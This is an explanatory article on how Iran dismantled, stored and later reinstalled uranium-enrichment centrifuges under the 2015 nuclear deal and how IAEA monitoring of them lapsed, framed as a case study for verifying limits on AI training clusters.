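# Iran's dismantled centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal, their reinstallation, and what they suggest about dismantling AI clusters

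## Centrifuges, cascades, breakout time and the 2015 deal

Under the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection of it. In return, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States lifted economic sanctions. The limits on uranium worked largely by taking equipment out of use. According to *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center (Samore, 2015), Iran had to dismantle two thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It was allowed to store them rather than destroy them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored the store. After 2019, as Iran left the deal's limits step by step, it reinstalled centrifuges.

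Iran's record of dismantling and reinstalling centrifuges interests people who design limits on AI training. An AI cluster consists of thousands of AI chips in a powered and cooled building, linked by a fast network so that they can all work on one training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Enforcing a limit on the largest training runs requires controlling something physical, and the chips are the obvious candidate because, like centrifuges, they are scarce and inspectors could count them. Both machines can do permitted as well as forbidden work, and their owners can remove them, store them and later reinstall them. No agreement has yet made a state dismantle an AI cluster, so estimates of the delay this would cause have to rely on cases like Iran's.

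### Enrichment

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, whose atoms split easily, and enrichment raises that share. Power reactors generally use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*. Some research reactors use 20 percent, and nuclear weapons typically use about 90 percent, which counts as weapons-grade.

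A centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast. The heavier uranium-238 drifts to the wall and the lighter uranium-235 collects near the centre, so the gas drawn from the centre is slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas that went in. To enrich it further, operators join many centrifuges into a cascade, with pipes that carry the richer gas forward to the next machine and the poorer gas back to the previous one. Each cascade at Iran's main plant held 164 or 174 machines, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Analysts usually count Iran's progress in whole cascades because a single centrifuge does so little.

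The process that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium. Gas enriched to 5 percent uranium-235 can be fed back in and enriched further, and most of the work needed to reach weapons grade has already been done by then. For example, 1,000 atoms of natural uranium include 7 atoms of uranium-235. To reach 20 percent, a plant has to remove 965 of the other atoms, leaving 7 atoms of uranium-235 in a total of 35. To get from there to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 27 more. This is a simplification, since real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way and effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed. But the Congressional Research Service similarly estimates that producing 20 percent uranium takes roughly 90 percent of the effort needed to produce weapons-grade material.

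A country that can make its own reactor fuel already has the kind of equipment that makes material for a bomb. Inspecting the machines will not show which use the country intends, and its government may not have decided. José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian secretary of state for science and technology, observed that a government developing the ability to make nuclear fuel does not have to decide early on about weapons. Some officials may want an energy source while others want to keep the option of weapons open, and both groups can support the same programme for years.

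The standard measure of enrichment work is the separative work unit (SWU). Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, defines it as the effort a plant spends separating uranium into a richer part and a poorer part. A plant's capacity is measured in SWU per year. Iran's centrifuge models differ so much in output that plants with the same number of machines can have very different capacities. The IR-1 is the oldest and weakest model, and the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 each do several times its work. A 2012 Israeli intelligence report credited the IR-2m with about three times the IR-1's output. The negotiators of the 2015 deal therefore specified the model as well as the number of centrifuges.

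### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that it depends on Iran's enrichment capacity and on the amount and enrichment level of the uranium it already has. Removing centrifuges reduces only enrichment capacity. Applied to AI, breakout time means the time needed to go from a permitted state to a prohibited capability.

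Before the deal, the usual estimate of Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The deal's limits were meant to stretch it to about a year and keep it there for at least ten years. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, an October 2021 analysis by Brewer, a former official of the US National Intelligence Council, describes this well-known one-year figure as "not enshrined in the agreement". American negotiators wanted a year and bargained for restrictions that would produce one, but Iran agreed only to the restrictions. By 2021, when diplomats were trying to revive the deal, the original restrictions looked as if they might soon yield less than a year, and Iran had little reason to accept tighter ones to meet a target it had never agreed to.

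The Americans chose a breakout time of one year for partly strategic and partly domestic reasons. The April 2026 version of *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* quotes Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, as saying that a year would leave enough time to organise an international response. It also quotes a State Department official who called the figure helpful in explaining the deal and "selling it politically". Brewer saw "nothing magical" in twelve months. He thought that, with the deal's monitoring in place, the United States would almost certainly detect an attempt and have time to respond even if breakout took only a matter of months. If he is right, the value of a given delay depends heavily on how quickly somebody detects the attempt.

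Breakout time covers only the time needed to produce enough enriched gas for one bomb. Turning that gas into a working weapon would take several more months or longer, according to *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. In the same guide, the association calls it very unlikely that Iran would break out to build a single untested bomb, and building several would take more material and time. The standard estimate also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use a secret one. Dismantling machines at a known site does not directly prevent that.

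When the negotiations ended in 2015, US intelligence judged that the weapon-building steps would take Iran about a year, and that Iran could carry them out while it was still enriching. A finished bomb would therefore have taken about a year with or without the deal, since the two or three months of enrichment needed without it would fit within that year. In October 2013, before the deal, Wendy Sherman, then a senior State Department official, had likewise told the Senate that Iran would need as much as one year. By these estimates, the deal lengthened enrichment but left the total time roughly unchanged. The longer enrichment time was still valuable, because enrichment at declared sites happens in large plants where inspectors can see it, while the later steps are easier to hide.

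### The three sites

Iran did its known enrichment in three plants, two of them at Natanz. The larger of these, the Fuel Enrichment Plant, is underground. Iran planned it for about 50,000 centrifuges and began enriching there in 2007. In May 2015, two months before the deal, it held about 15,400 IR-1 centrifuges and about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m model. Only about 9,150 of the IR-1s and none of the IR-2ms were enriching uranium, so any estimate of the plant's capacity depends on whether one counts all installed machines or only those operating.

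The Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant, where Iran tests new centrifuge models, is above ground at Natanz. It is small, but Iran first enriched uranium to 20 percent there, in February 2010.

The third plant, Fordow, lies in tunnels inside a mountain near the city of Qom, on a Revolutionary Guards base; the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* describes it as deeply buried. Iran told the IAEA about the plant only in September 2009, when construction was well under way. Four days after the agency received Iran's letter, American, British and French officials disclosed that they already had intelligence on the site. Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges, which American officials argued were too few to supply a power reactor but enough to produce roughly one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. Iran said it needed a reserve plant in case somebody bombed Natanz.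 Because the same centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or weapons material, a site's size and location can be important evidence of its purpose.

### The bargain and its dates

*The Final Deal* (United States Institute of Peace, 2015) reproduces the text of the deal. Its main terms required Iran, for 15 years, to enrich uranium only at Natanz and to no more than 3.67 percent, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas or its equivalent. For 10 years, Iran would limit its enrichment capacity at Natanz to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. It would turn Fordow into a research centre with no uranium in it, and store the surplus centrifuges from both sites under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran also agreed to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium, the other material for a bomb.

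Some of these terms were easier to undo than others. Samore judged that Iran would need at least a few years to restore the Arak reactor to its original design, but could reverse the enrichment limits in a few months to a few years. He called the enrichment limits less robust for that reason, but added that inspectors would quickly detect any reversal. The case for storing centrifuges therefore depended from the start as much on detection as on the work of reinstalling them.

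The second part of the deal was inspection. Iran accepted a long-term IAEA presence, 25 years of monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate and 20 years of surveillance of key centrifuge parts. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. The IAEA estimated the extra cost at €9.2 million a year.

In exchange, Iran got relief from UN, European and American sanctions, including those on its oil sales and banks. Under a procedure known as snapback, any party to the deal could complain to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia or China could not use a veto to block the sanctions' return, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

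The parties concluded the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015, after nearly two years of talks, and the Security Council endorsed it six days later in Resolution 2231. The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA's director general confirmed that Iran had completed the preparatory steps (IAEA 2016). President Trump objected, among other things, that the physical limits would lapse after 10 to 15 years. In May 2018 he withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring American sanctions.

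Iran stayed within the main enrichment limits for about another year. It then began to exceed them, arguing that the remaining parties were doing too little to preserve the benefits it had been promised. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran's enriched uranium stockpile had passed the 300-kilogram limit, reaching about 304 kilograms. A week later the agency verified that Iran was enriching beyond the 3.67 percent limit; Iran put the level at about 4.5 percent. These breaches were small, but larger ones followed within months. According to Brewer, from January 2020 Iran no longer recognised most of the key limits on enrichment.

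The deal ended in 2025. That June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. By November 2026, IAEA inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They also had not seen another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is.

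On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked snapback, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September. Resolution 2231 and its snapback procedure would have expired three weeks later, on 18 October. China, Iran and Russia maintain that the three European governments had no standing to use the procedure and that the resolution expired on the planned date. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) follows the dispute up to September 2026. The dispute matters for the sanctions but not for the centrifuges, because Iran no longer accepts the deal's limits whichever side is right. The first limits on enrichment capacity had been due to expire in January 2026.

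## What Iran had to remove and what it could leave in place

*Annex I* of the deal, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the equipment Iran had to remove from each of its three enrichment plants. Every list includes centrifuges and their pipework. The lists differ in how much other equipment Iran had to remove, such as wiring and pumps, and therefore in how much work a later restart would take.

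### The main plant at Natanz

Paragraph 27 limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1s in no more than 30 cascades and required it to leave those cascades in their existing arrangement. According to *Uranium*, a chapter of Samore's guide to the deal, that arrangement was not the best one for making highly enriched uranium, and the estimate of a one-year breakout time relied partly on Iran not changing it.

Paragraph 29 required Iran to move the surplus to Hall B, one of the plant's two production halls. Iran had fitted out the other, Hall A. Its design had room for 144 cascades, or about 25,000 centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015). By October 2015 Iran had installed 96 cascades there and finished preparatory work for the other 48. The deal left 114 of the 144 cascade places in Hall A without centrifuges.

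Besides the machines, Iran had to remove the pipework that carried uranium gas through each surplus cascade, along with its valves and pressure sensors. It also had to remove the frequency inverters, which control the electricity that drives the centrifuges. Finally, it had to remove the equipment from one withdrawal station, where the plant collects gas after enrichment. Iran gave up little by doing so, since the station was already out of service.

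Iran could use stored IR-1 centrifuges to replace ones that failed in the working cascades, once the IAEA had confirmed the failure (paragraphs 29 and 30). A centrifuge leaving storage was therefore not in itself a sign of cheating. Under paragraph 62, Iran could not make new IR-1s until its stock of spares fell to 500.

### The pilot plant

The pilot plant held two test cascades of advanced machines, one of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s, with 164 places each. Iran could finish its tests but then had to move the machines to Hall B (paragraphs 33 and 34). Although the machines were few, removing them mattered because, as *Uranium* points out, it stopped Iran from experimenting with full-size cascades of advanced centrifuges for ten years.

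Iran could keep testing advanced models in small numbers, such as a cascade of up to ten IR-4s, as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium. Paragraph 42 required it to refit two of the plant's research lines for this smaller scale, so restoring a full-size test cascade there would take more than bringing the machines back.

The pilot plant also had two cascades of IR-1s, with 328 machines between them. Under paragraph 41, Iran sent one of these cascades to Hall B, together with its pipework, valves, sensors and inverters. The other stayed in place, but Iran had to disable it, partly by injecting epoxy resin into its pipes.

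### Fordow

Fordow had room for 16 cascades across two wings. Only four of its cascades had ever enriched uranium. The deal's ban on uranium at the site was to last 15 years (paragraph 45), but Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, in six cascades in one wing (paragraph 46).

Four of the six cascades remained almost complete, because Iran had to remove only the pipework that allowed one cascade to feed another. Two of these four would stand idle. The other two would keep spinning without uranium until Iran and Russia had converted the remaining pair to make stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive materials used in medicine and industry. The pair to be converted had never held uranium. Iran had to remove most of the uranium pipework from these two cascades, but stored it at Fordow rather than Natanz.

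Iran had to strip the rest of the site more thoroughly. Paragraph 47 covers two further cascades in the wing that Iran kept, and paragraph 48 covers all of the other wing. The EEAS's *Annex 5 implementation plan* required Iran to remove the centrifuges, pipework and inverters before the deal took effect. Iran then had another year to remove cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and, in the other wing, the blocks the centrifuges stood on.

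The table compares the three lists.

| Equipment | Natanz main plant, surplus cascades (para. 29) | Fordow, two cascades in the wing Iran kept (para. 47) | Fordow, the other wing (para. 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uranium gas pipework and valves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure sensors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frequency inverters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stations for feeding in and withdrawing gas | One withdrawal station, already out of service | Not listed | All |
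| Electrical cabling | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Control cabinets | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Vacuum pumps | Only those of the one withdrawal station | Yes | Yes |
| Mounting blocks | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

### What the shorter Natanz list meant for a restart

Iran could leave the unlisted equipment in Hall A. It may have removed more than it had to, but the IAEA's January 2016 confirmation doesn't mention the removal of any cabling, cabinets or mounting blocks at Natanz. Annex I gives no reinstallation times, so what follows is inferred from the lists.

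Cabling and control cabinets are part of a hall's fixed installation. If they stay, workers reinstalling a cascade can connect it to the existing power and control system. In the stripped parts of Fordow, they would have to rebuild that system first.

Centrifuges run in a near-vacuum, so a cascade cannot start without vacuum pumps, even if every centrifuge is back in its place. Iran could keep the pumps of its surplus cascades at Natanz, but had to remove the pumps from the space it cleared at Fordow, which had room for eight to ten cascades.

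The mounting blocks fix each centrifuge's position. Iran could reinstall centrifuges on blocks left in place, but where it removed the blocks, it would have to fit out the floor again first. It removed them only from the second wing at Fordow, which makes that wing the most thoroughly dismantled part of the programme.

Natanz needed most of its withdrawal stations for the 30 cascades that kept running. Before the deal, the stations in service had handled 54 cascades, so Iran could probably have added many cascades before it ran short of equipment to collect the gas. In the second wing at Fordow, Iran would have had to replace the stations before producing anything.

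Storing the equipment in Hall B was convenient for the inspectors, who already had the right to visit Natanz daily, but it also helped Iran. To refill the main plant, Iran would only have to move equipment from one hall to the other, with the same workforce and without taking anything off the site. Refilling Fordow would mean transporting the machines back from Natanz.

None of this makes Fordow as a whole the slower site to restart, because the long list applied only to what Iran had to remove. Iran could leave the four nearly complete cascades in place. At 174 machines each, they held about 700 centrifuges, installed and connected, and two of the cascades were still spinning. Iran could enrich with these without taking any centrifuges out of storage.

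### The counts before and after

The IAEA counted the centrifuges before removal began and again once the deal was in force. The difference between the two counts is the number removed, which excludes centrifuges at the pilot plant. The later figures come from the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 26 February 2016.

| Plant and model | Before | Left in place | Removed |
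|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant, IR-1 | 15,420 | 5,060 | 10,360 |
| Natanz main plant, IR-2m | 1,008 | 0 | 1,008 |
| Fordow, IR-1 | 2,710 | 1,044 | 1,666 |
| Total | 19,138 | 6,104 | 13,034 |

Iran thus removed 68 percent of its installed machines, which most descriptions of the deal give as "two thirds". Other published totals differ a little because of rounding. For example, *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) gives the number removed from Fordow as about 2,000, starting from a rounded 3,000 installed.

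The cut in working capacity was smaller. About 9,900 centrifuges were enriching uranium before the deal, including about 700 at Fordow. The deal allowed 5,060 to enrich afterwards, so the number fell by about half. *Uranium* puts the reduction at only about a third of the operating machines, apparently because it counts those left at Fordow as still operating. Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran* overstates the number of IR-1s operating before the deal as nearly 20,000, which is roughly the number installed.

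Of the 11,368 machines that Iran removed from the main plant, about 4,100 had been enriching uranium and about 7,300 had been idle. Removing the idle machines reduced how much uranium Iran could have enriched at short notice, though not how much it was already enriching. A breakout estimate has to account for that reduction.

Counting machines also understates the importance of the IR-2ms. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), an IR-2m in a full cascade achieved about 3.7 SWU per year, against 0.9 to 1.0 for an IR-1. At those rates, the 1,008 IR-2ms removed from the main plant could do about 3,700 SWU per year, and the 5,060 IR-1s that Iran kept could do roughly 4,500 to 5,060. The IR-2ms were fewer than a tenth of the machines removed, but they had at least 70 percent of the capacity of all the centrifuges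 still enriching at Natanz.

### How fast the machines came out

Iran could begin removing equipment on 18 October 2015, when the parties formally adopted the deal. On 15 November, the IAEA found 4,112 fewer IR-1s and 160 fewer IR-2ms at the main Natanz plant, and 258 fewer IR-1s in place at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that Iran had removed an average of about 147 IR-1s and six IR-2ms a day at Natanz, in an analysis reprinted in The Iran Primer's *UN* (2015). World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* (2015) gives a figure of nine a day for Fordow.

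The institute suggested that Iran might have been slow to remove the IR-2ms because it was handling its better machines more carefully, or because it had started on them late. On 15 November it still had 848 IR-2ms to remove, which would have taken until April 2016 at six a day. But the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), issued on 16 January, confirmed that all of them were in Hall B, so Iran must have averaged about 14 a day after mid-November. A late start explains this faster pace better than care alone, though Iran could have been careful and put more people on the job.

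Iran probably removed IR-1s faster than the average of 147 a day when it was working on them, because the average covers all 28 days and Iran did not work on all of them. In the first week of November, Iran announced that work had begun, according to Reuters' *Iran has stopped dismantling nuclear centrifuges* (2015). By 10 November, Ali Shamkhani, the secretary of Iran's National Security Council, had said that the process had "stopped with a warning". Conservative members of parliament had complained to President Rouhani that it was too rushed. In RFE/RL's *Iran Stops Dismantling Centrifuges After Hard-Line Criticism*, the head of the parliament's commission on the deal confirms the stoppage at Fordow but does not mention Natanz, so it is not clear how far it extended.

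Iran began with the machines that were easiest to remove. None of those removed by mid-November had been enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. Samore had pointed out in October that centrifuges that had never been used were not contaminated with uranium, so removing them raised no serious safety problem. Later batches included the roughly 4,100 centrifuges from working cascades.

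Even so, Iran finished on time. Between 18 October and 16 January it removed about 13,000 centrifuges from the two large plants, or about 145 a day. It had a strong reason to hurry, because the sanctions would stay in place until the IAEA confirmed that the work was complete.

Iran's hurry may have damaged some of the centrifuges. In an interview for The World's *Iran starts to dismantle its nuclear infrastructure* (2015), Samore said Iran would have to be "very careful" in taking its centrifuges apart if it wanted to be able to reinstall them, but could do "a quick and dirty job" and save a lot of time if it wanted sanctions relief soon. The IAEA's counts show how many machines went into storage, but not how many would still work when they came out, so anyone estimating how fast Iran could rebuild had to make an assumption about their condition.

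Fordow took longer to finish. In November 2015 the centrifuges that Iran had taken out were still lying in the cascade hall there. By 16 January 2016 Iran had removed every surplus centrifuge from its position, along with the pipework, but it had another year to remove the cabling, cabinets, pumps and blocks. The IAEA (2017) announced that inspectors had verified on 15 January 2017, a day before the deadline, that this work was complete and the equipment was in storage at Natanz. *Iran sticks to deadline of nuclear deal with centrifuge move* (Murphy, 2017) reports that hundreds of centrifuges had also been moved to Natanz by then. The year is an upper limit on the time the second stage required, because Iran already had its sanctions relief and gained nothing by finishing early.

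### The plan to take the machines out again

On the day the deal took effect, Iran gave the IAEA a long-term plan for its enrichment programme, including when the advanced centrifuges would leave storage. The plan was confidential, but the Associated Press obtained it in July 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security published most of its wording soon afterwards. Under the plan, from year 11 of the deal, Iran "will retrieve IR-2m and/or IR-4 centrifuges from storage" and use them to produce enriched uranium. These centrifuges would gradually replace the IR-1s and add to the plant's capacity. Counting from January 2016, year 11 began in January 2026, although the institute's report puts it a year later.

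By the end of year 13, Iran planned to have between 2,500 and 3,500 of these machines running. It could install 3,500 if each did 3.6 SWU per year or less, but only 2,500 if each did 5 or more. Between those values, the number would fall in proportion as performance rose. At either 3.6 or 5 SWU per machine, the total would be about 12,500 SWU per year, roughly two and a half times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s.

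The store could have supplied a large part of this. It held about 1,170 IR-2ms from the two Natanz plants and 164 IR-4s. Iran had achieved outputs of 3.7 and 3.8 SWU per year in full cascades, and at those outputs the formula allows around 3,300 or 3,400 machines. Iran would therefore have had about 40 percent of them ready on the first day of year 11 and needed to make the rest.

The other parties had negotiated the plan's contents with Iran and approved them before the deal took effect, so both sides understood storage as a pause of about ten years for these models. The plan was weaker as a legal commitment. Paragraph 52 of Annex I calls its contents "voluntary commitments" by which Iran will abide. Chin and Lincy considered it neither restrictive nor binding, and the institute worried that Iran might speed it up unilaterally after year 10, leaving the other parties with no clear remedy.

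Hall B's use as a store was also temporary. Under paragraph 53, Iran would begin fitting out the hall after year 10 for the IR-8, its most advanced centrifuge model, and it would then become a production hall.

In October 2015, Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, called on the government to plan for 190,000 SWU of enrichment per year within 15 years, roughly 40 times the capacity of the remaining IR-1s. The stored centrifuges, about 12,000 IR-1s and 1,300 advanced machines, would have supplied less than a tenth of this target. Reinstalling them could have sped up the first months of rebuilding, but almost all of the capacity Khamenei wanted would have had to come from new centrifuges.

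## How inspectors watched the stored machines

Iran's surplus centrifuges stayed in the same plant as the ones it was still running, so the other parties relied on the IAEA to notice if Iran moved any. Paragraph 70 of Annex I let the agency keep the store under "continuous monitoring" for 15 years, five years longer than the limit of 5,060 working centrifuges was due to last.

### Counts, seals, cameras and visits

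The IAEA had counts from before and after the removal, so any later count of the store should have matched the number removed, minus the machines Iran had permission to take out.

Between counts, the agency relied on containment and surveillance, which mostly means seals and cameras. A seal on a door or container shows whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors have to check an ordinary seal in person, but paragraph 67 also allowed electronic seals, which transmit their status to inspectors within the site. Cameras can also show what someone carried out, which a seal can't.

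Paragraph 71 also allowed inspectors to visit any part of the two Natanz plants, every day if they asked to. To make this practical, Iran agreed to issue long-term visas, provide offices at its nuclear sites and raise the number of inspectors cleared to work in the country to between 130 and 150. The IAEA (2016) reported in June of that year that its remote systems were sending 25 percent more images and data from Iran each day than before the deal took effect, and that it had increased its staff for Iran by almost a quarter in a year. These figures cover the whole nuclear programme, of which the store was a small part.

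### The permitted way out

The IAEA could not keep Hall B locked for ten years, because the deal let Iran take spare IR-1s from it. Iran could remove one machine for each failure that inspectors confirmed (paragraphs 29.1 and 30), so the number of working machines stayed the same. Inspectors could compare withdrawals with confirmed failures, and any withdrawal without a matching failure would be a breach.

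In the roughly three months before 23 February 2021, Iran took 97 IR-1s out of storage as replacements, about one a day, according to the IAEA's report of that date.

The more powerful IR-2ms were easier to police. Iran had no working IR-2m cascades after January 2016, so it had practically no permitted reason to remove an IR-2m from storage before year 11.

Iran also could not get extra machines by making them, because the deal banned new IR-1s until the spares ran down to 500 (paragraph 62). After that, Iran could make them only to maintain that stock, and no faster than its machines were failing on average. About 12,000 IR-1s were in storage, and at the early 2021 rate of withdrawals, getting down to 500 would have taken around 30 years, so in practice the rule banned new IR-1s for the full ten years it covered.

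### Rotor tubes and bellows

Even a perfect record of the stored machines would have been of limited use if Iran could build new centrifuges in secret. The deal therefore also included monitoring of two centrifuge components, rotor tubes and bellows, for 20 years (paragraphs 79 and 80). Every centrifuge needs a rotor, the part that spins, so a complete count of rotor tubes limits how many centrifuges a country can have.

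Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside existing centrifuges, and had to report any changes. Inspectors checked the inventory by counting and numbering the parts. Iran also declared all the locations and equipment it used to make these parts, and the IAEA monitored the equipment continuously.

The negotiators also treated rotors as the critical part in the rules for future production. From the end of year 8, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors until after year 10 (paragraph 63).

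The Institute for Science and International Security pointed out that the IAEA could not determine whether Iran had declared all its rotors and bellows. The inventory covered only declared parts, so the ceiling was reliable only if Iran's first declaration was complete. To use a hidden stock, Iran would still have needed uranium and a secret plant, and the deal's monitoring of uranium ore concentrate gave inspectors another chance to notice such an effort.

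### Delay and warning

Storing the centrifuges caused delay, because Iran had to move them back, connect them and start them before it could use them. Monitoring gave other governments warning that Iran had begun this work. The delay was useful to those governments only if they learned of the breach and acted before the machines were running again.

Suppose that reinstalling the machines and enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes six months (an invented figure). If inspectors notice on the first day, other governments have six months to respond. If inspectors learn of it from a recording they collect every three months, governments may have only three months left. If nobody is watching, governments may get no time at all. Governments also need some of their warning time to agree on a response.

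While full monitoring lasted, inspectors gave warning quickly. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow on 4 January 2021, and inspectors there confirmed it the same day. The IAEA also tracked the return of the IR-2ms to the main Natanz plant cascade by cascade. In December 2020 Iran told the agency it intended to install three more IR-2m cascades there. On 30 January 2021 inspectors verified that one of them had started operating, and three weeks later they found another complete but idle and the last still under construction.

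These machines probably came from the store. It had held about 1,170 IR-2ms, enough for all six IR-2m cascades that Iran had installed or planned at the plant by then.

The IAEA told member states of such changes between its quarterly reports, sending eleven updates between the reports of November 2020 and February 2021. Much of the warning came from Iran, which announced its plans in advance. The inspectors confirmed that Iran was doing what it had announced and, at the sites they could visit, nothing more.

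The monitoring worked, but the warning did not stop the reinstallation and the response did not reverse it. The United States had already left the deal and restored its sanctions, so it had less left to threaten Iran with. France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not invoke snapback until August 2025, more than four years after inspectors watched Iran reinstall the IR-2m cascades. Iran was expanding its capacity openly and in steps, and governments might well have reacted faster to a sudden dash for a bomb.

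### How Iran reduced the monitoring

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly covers nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. The 2015 deal added continuous surveillance of stored centrifuges and of the workshops that made their parts. Iran could therefore stop this surveillance while still admitting inspectors to its enrichment plants.

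On 15 February 2021, Iran gave the IAEA eight days' notice that it would end all the deal's transparency measures, including those on enrichment and centrifuge parts. It acted under a law that its parliament had passed to press for the lifting of sanctions. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, flew to Tehran and on 21 February agreed a temporary arrangement of up to three months.

Under this arrangement the agency's equipment kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over at an unspecified later date (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*). Such recordings might eventually help inspectors reconstruct what had happened, but they gave no warning because nobody outside Iran could watch them in time to act.

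The arrangement was extended by one month, to 24 June 2021. The cameras' memory cards and batteries had to be replaced at least every three months, but Iran did not let inspectors do this by the 24 August deadline. In September it agreed to let inspectors service the equipment but still withheld the recordings.

In April 2021 an explosion at Natanz, which Albright and colleagues attribute to sabotage, put many centrifuges out of action. By late August Iran had restored nearly all the lost cascades, but the IAEA could not report how many IR-1s had come out of storage to do this. Iran was probably withdrawing many stored machines to replace failed ones, as the deal allowed, and inspectors could no longer check the withdrawals against the failures.

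After February 2021, inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants, so they could still see centrifuges once Iran had installed them. Just before the bombing of June 2025, the IAEA could state that the three plants held 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges. But inspectors could now detect that a machine had left storage only when it appeared in a cascade. If Iran took the machine to an undeclared site instead, they might get no warning.

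The agency became even less able to monitor production after June 2021, when sabotage hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran later presented the four cameras from the site, of which one was destroyed and another badly damaged. According to Albright and colleagues, the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Failure to Cooperate with the IAEA is Raising Tensions* reports that Iran then turned inspectors away from Karaj once in September and twice in October. In October they had come to install new cameras or to confirm that production had not resumed.

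In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. Some of it returned in 2023. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA: Monitoring Devices Return to Some Iranian Sites* mentions monitoring equipment at two enrichment plants and cameras at a site in Isfahan where Iran made centrifuge parts. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was still waiting for Iran to allow the other equipment it had agreed to months earlier.

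The returned cameras could record what the Isfahan site made from then on, but not what Iran's workshops had made while nobody was filming. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that it would not be able to restore it. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of every change since the previous count, which lets inspectors trust their current one. If Iran reopened every workshop tomorrow, inspectors could count the parts it showed them, but they could not use their own records to establish that it had no others.

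This loss also weakened the case for storing the machines. The original estimates of delay assumed that Iran would have to reinstall known machines at known plants. Any centrifuges Iran made unseen after February 2021 would not come from Hall B, so inspectors could not detect their use by checking the seals there.

### Access in late 2026

Inspectors last entered the main Natanz plant on 27 May 2025, Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant on 11 June. The bombing began on 13 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Satellite images indicated direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz, where the machines had been stored, and damage to workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. The agency has been unable to establish how many centrifuges survived in the cascades, in storage or elsewhere.

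Some inspections resumed that autumn. In November 2025 Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors had visited many of the sites unaffected by the attacks (IAEA 2025). The next day, after the board passed a resolution on Iran, Iran ended its September agreement with the agency on resuming inspections. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency again stopped its work there.

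Since then inspectors have returned to one place, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They went in early June and from 12 to 15 September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), which describes the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. The reactor runs on Russian uranium, so inspectors learn nothing about Iran's centrifuges by visiting it. In June the IAEA had said it could not provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran had or whether Iran had stopped making them. It said it had lacked access to the workshops since February 2021, so the cameras reinstalled in 2023 had evidently not restored that access.

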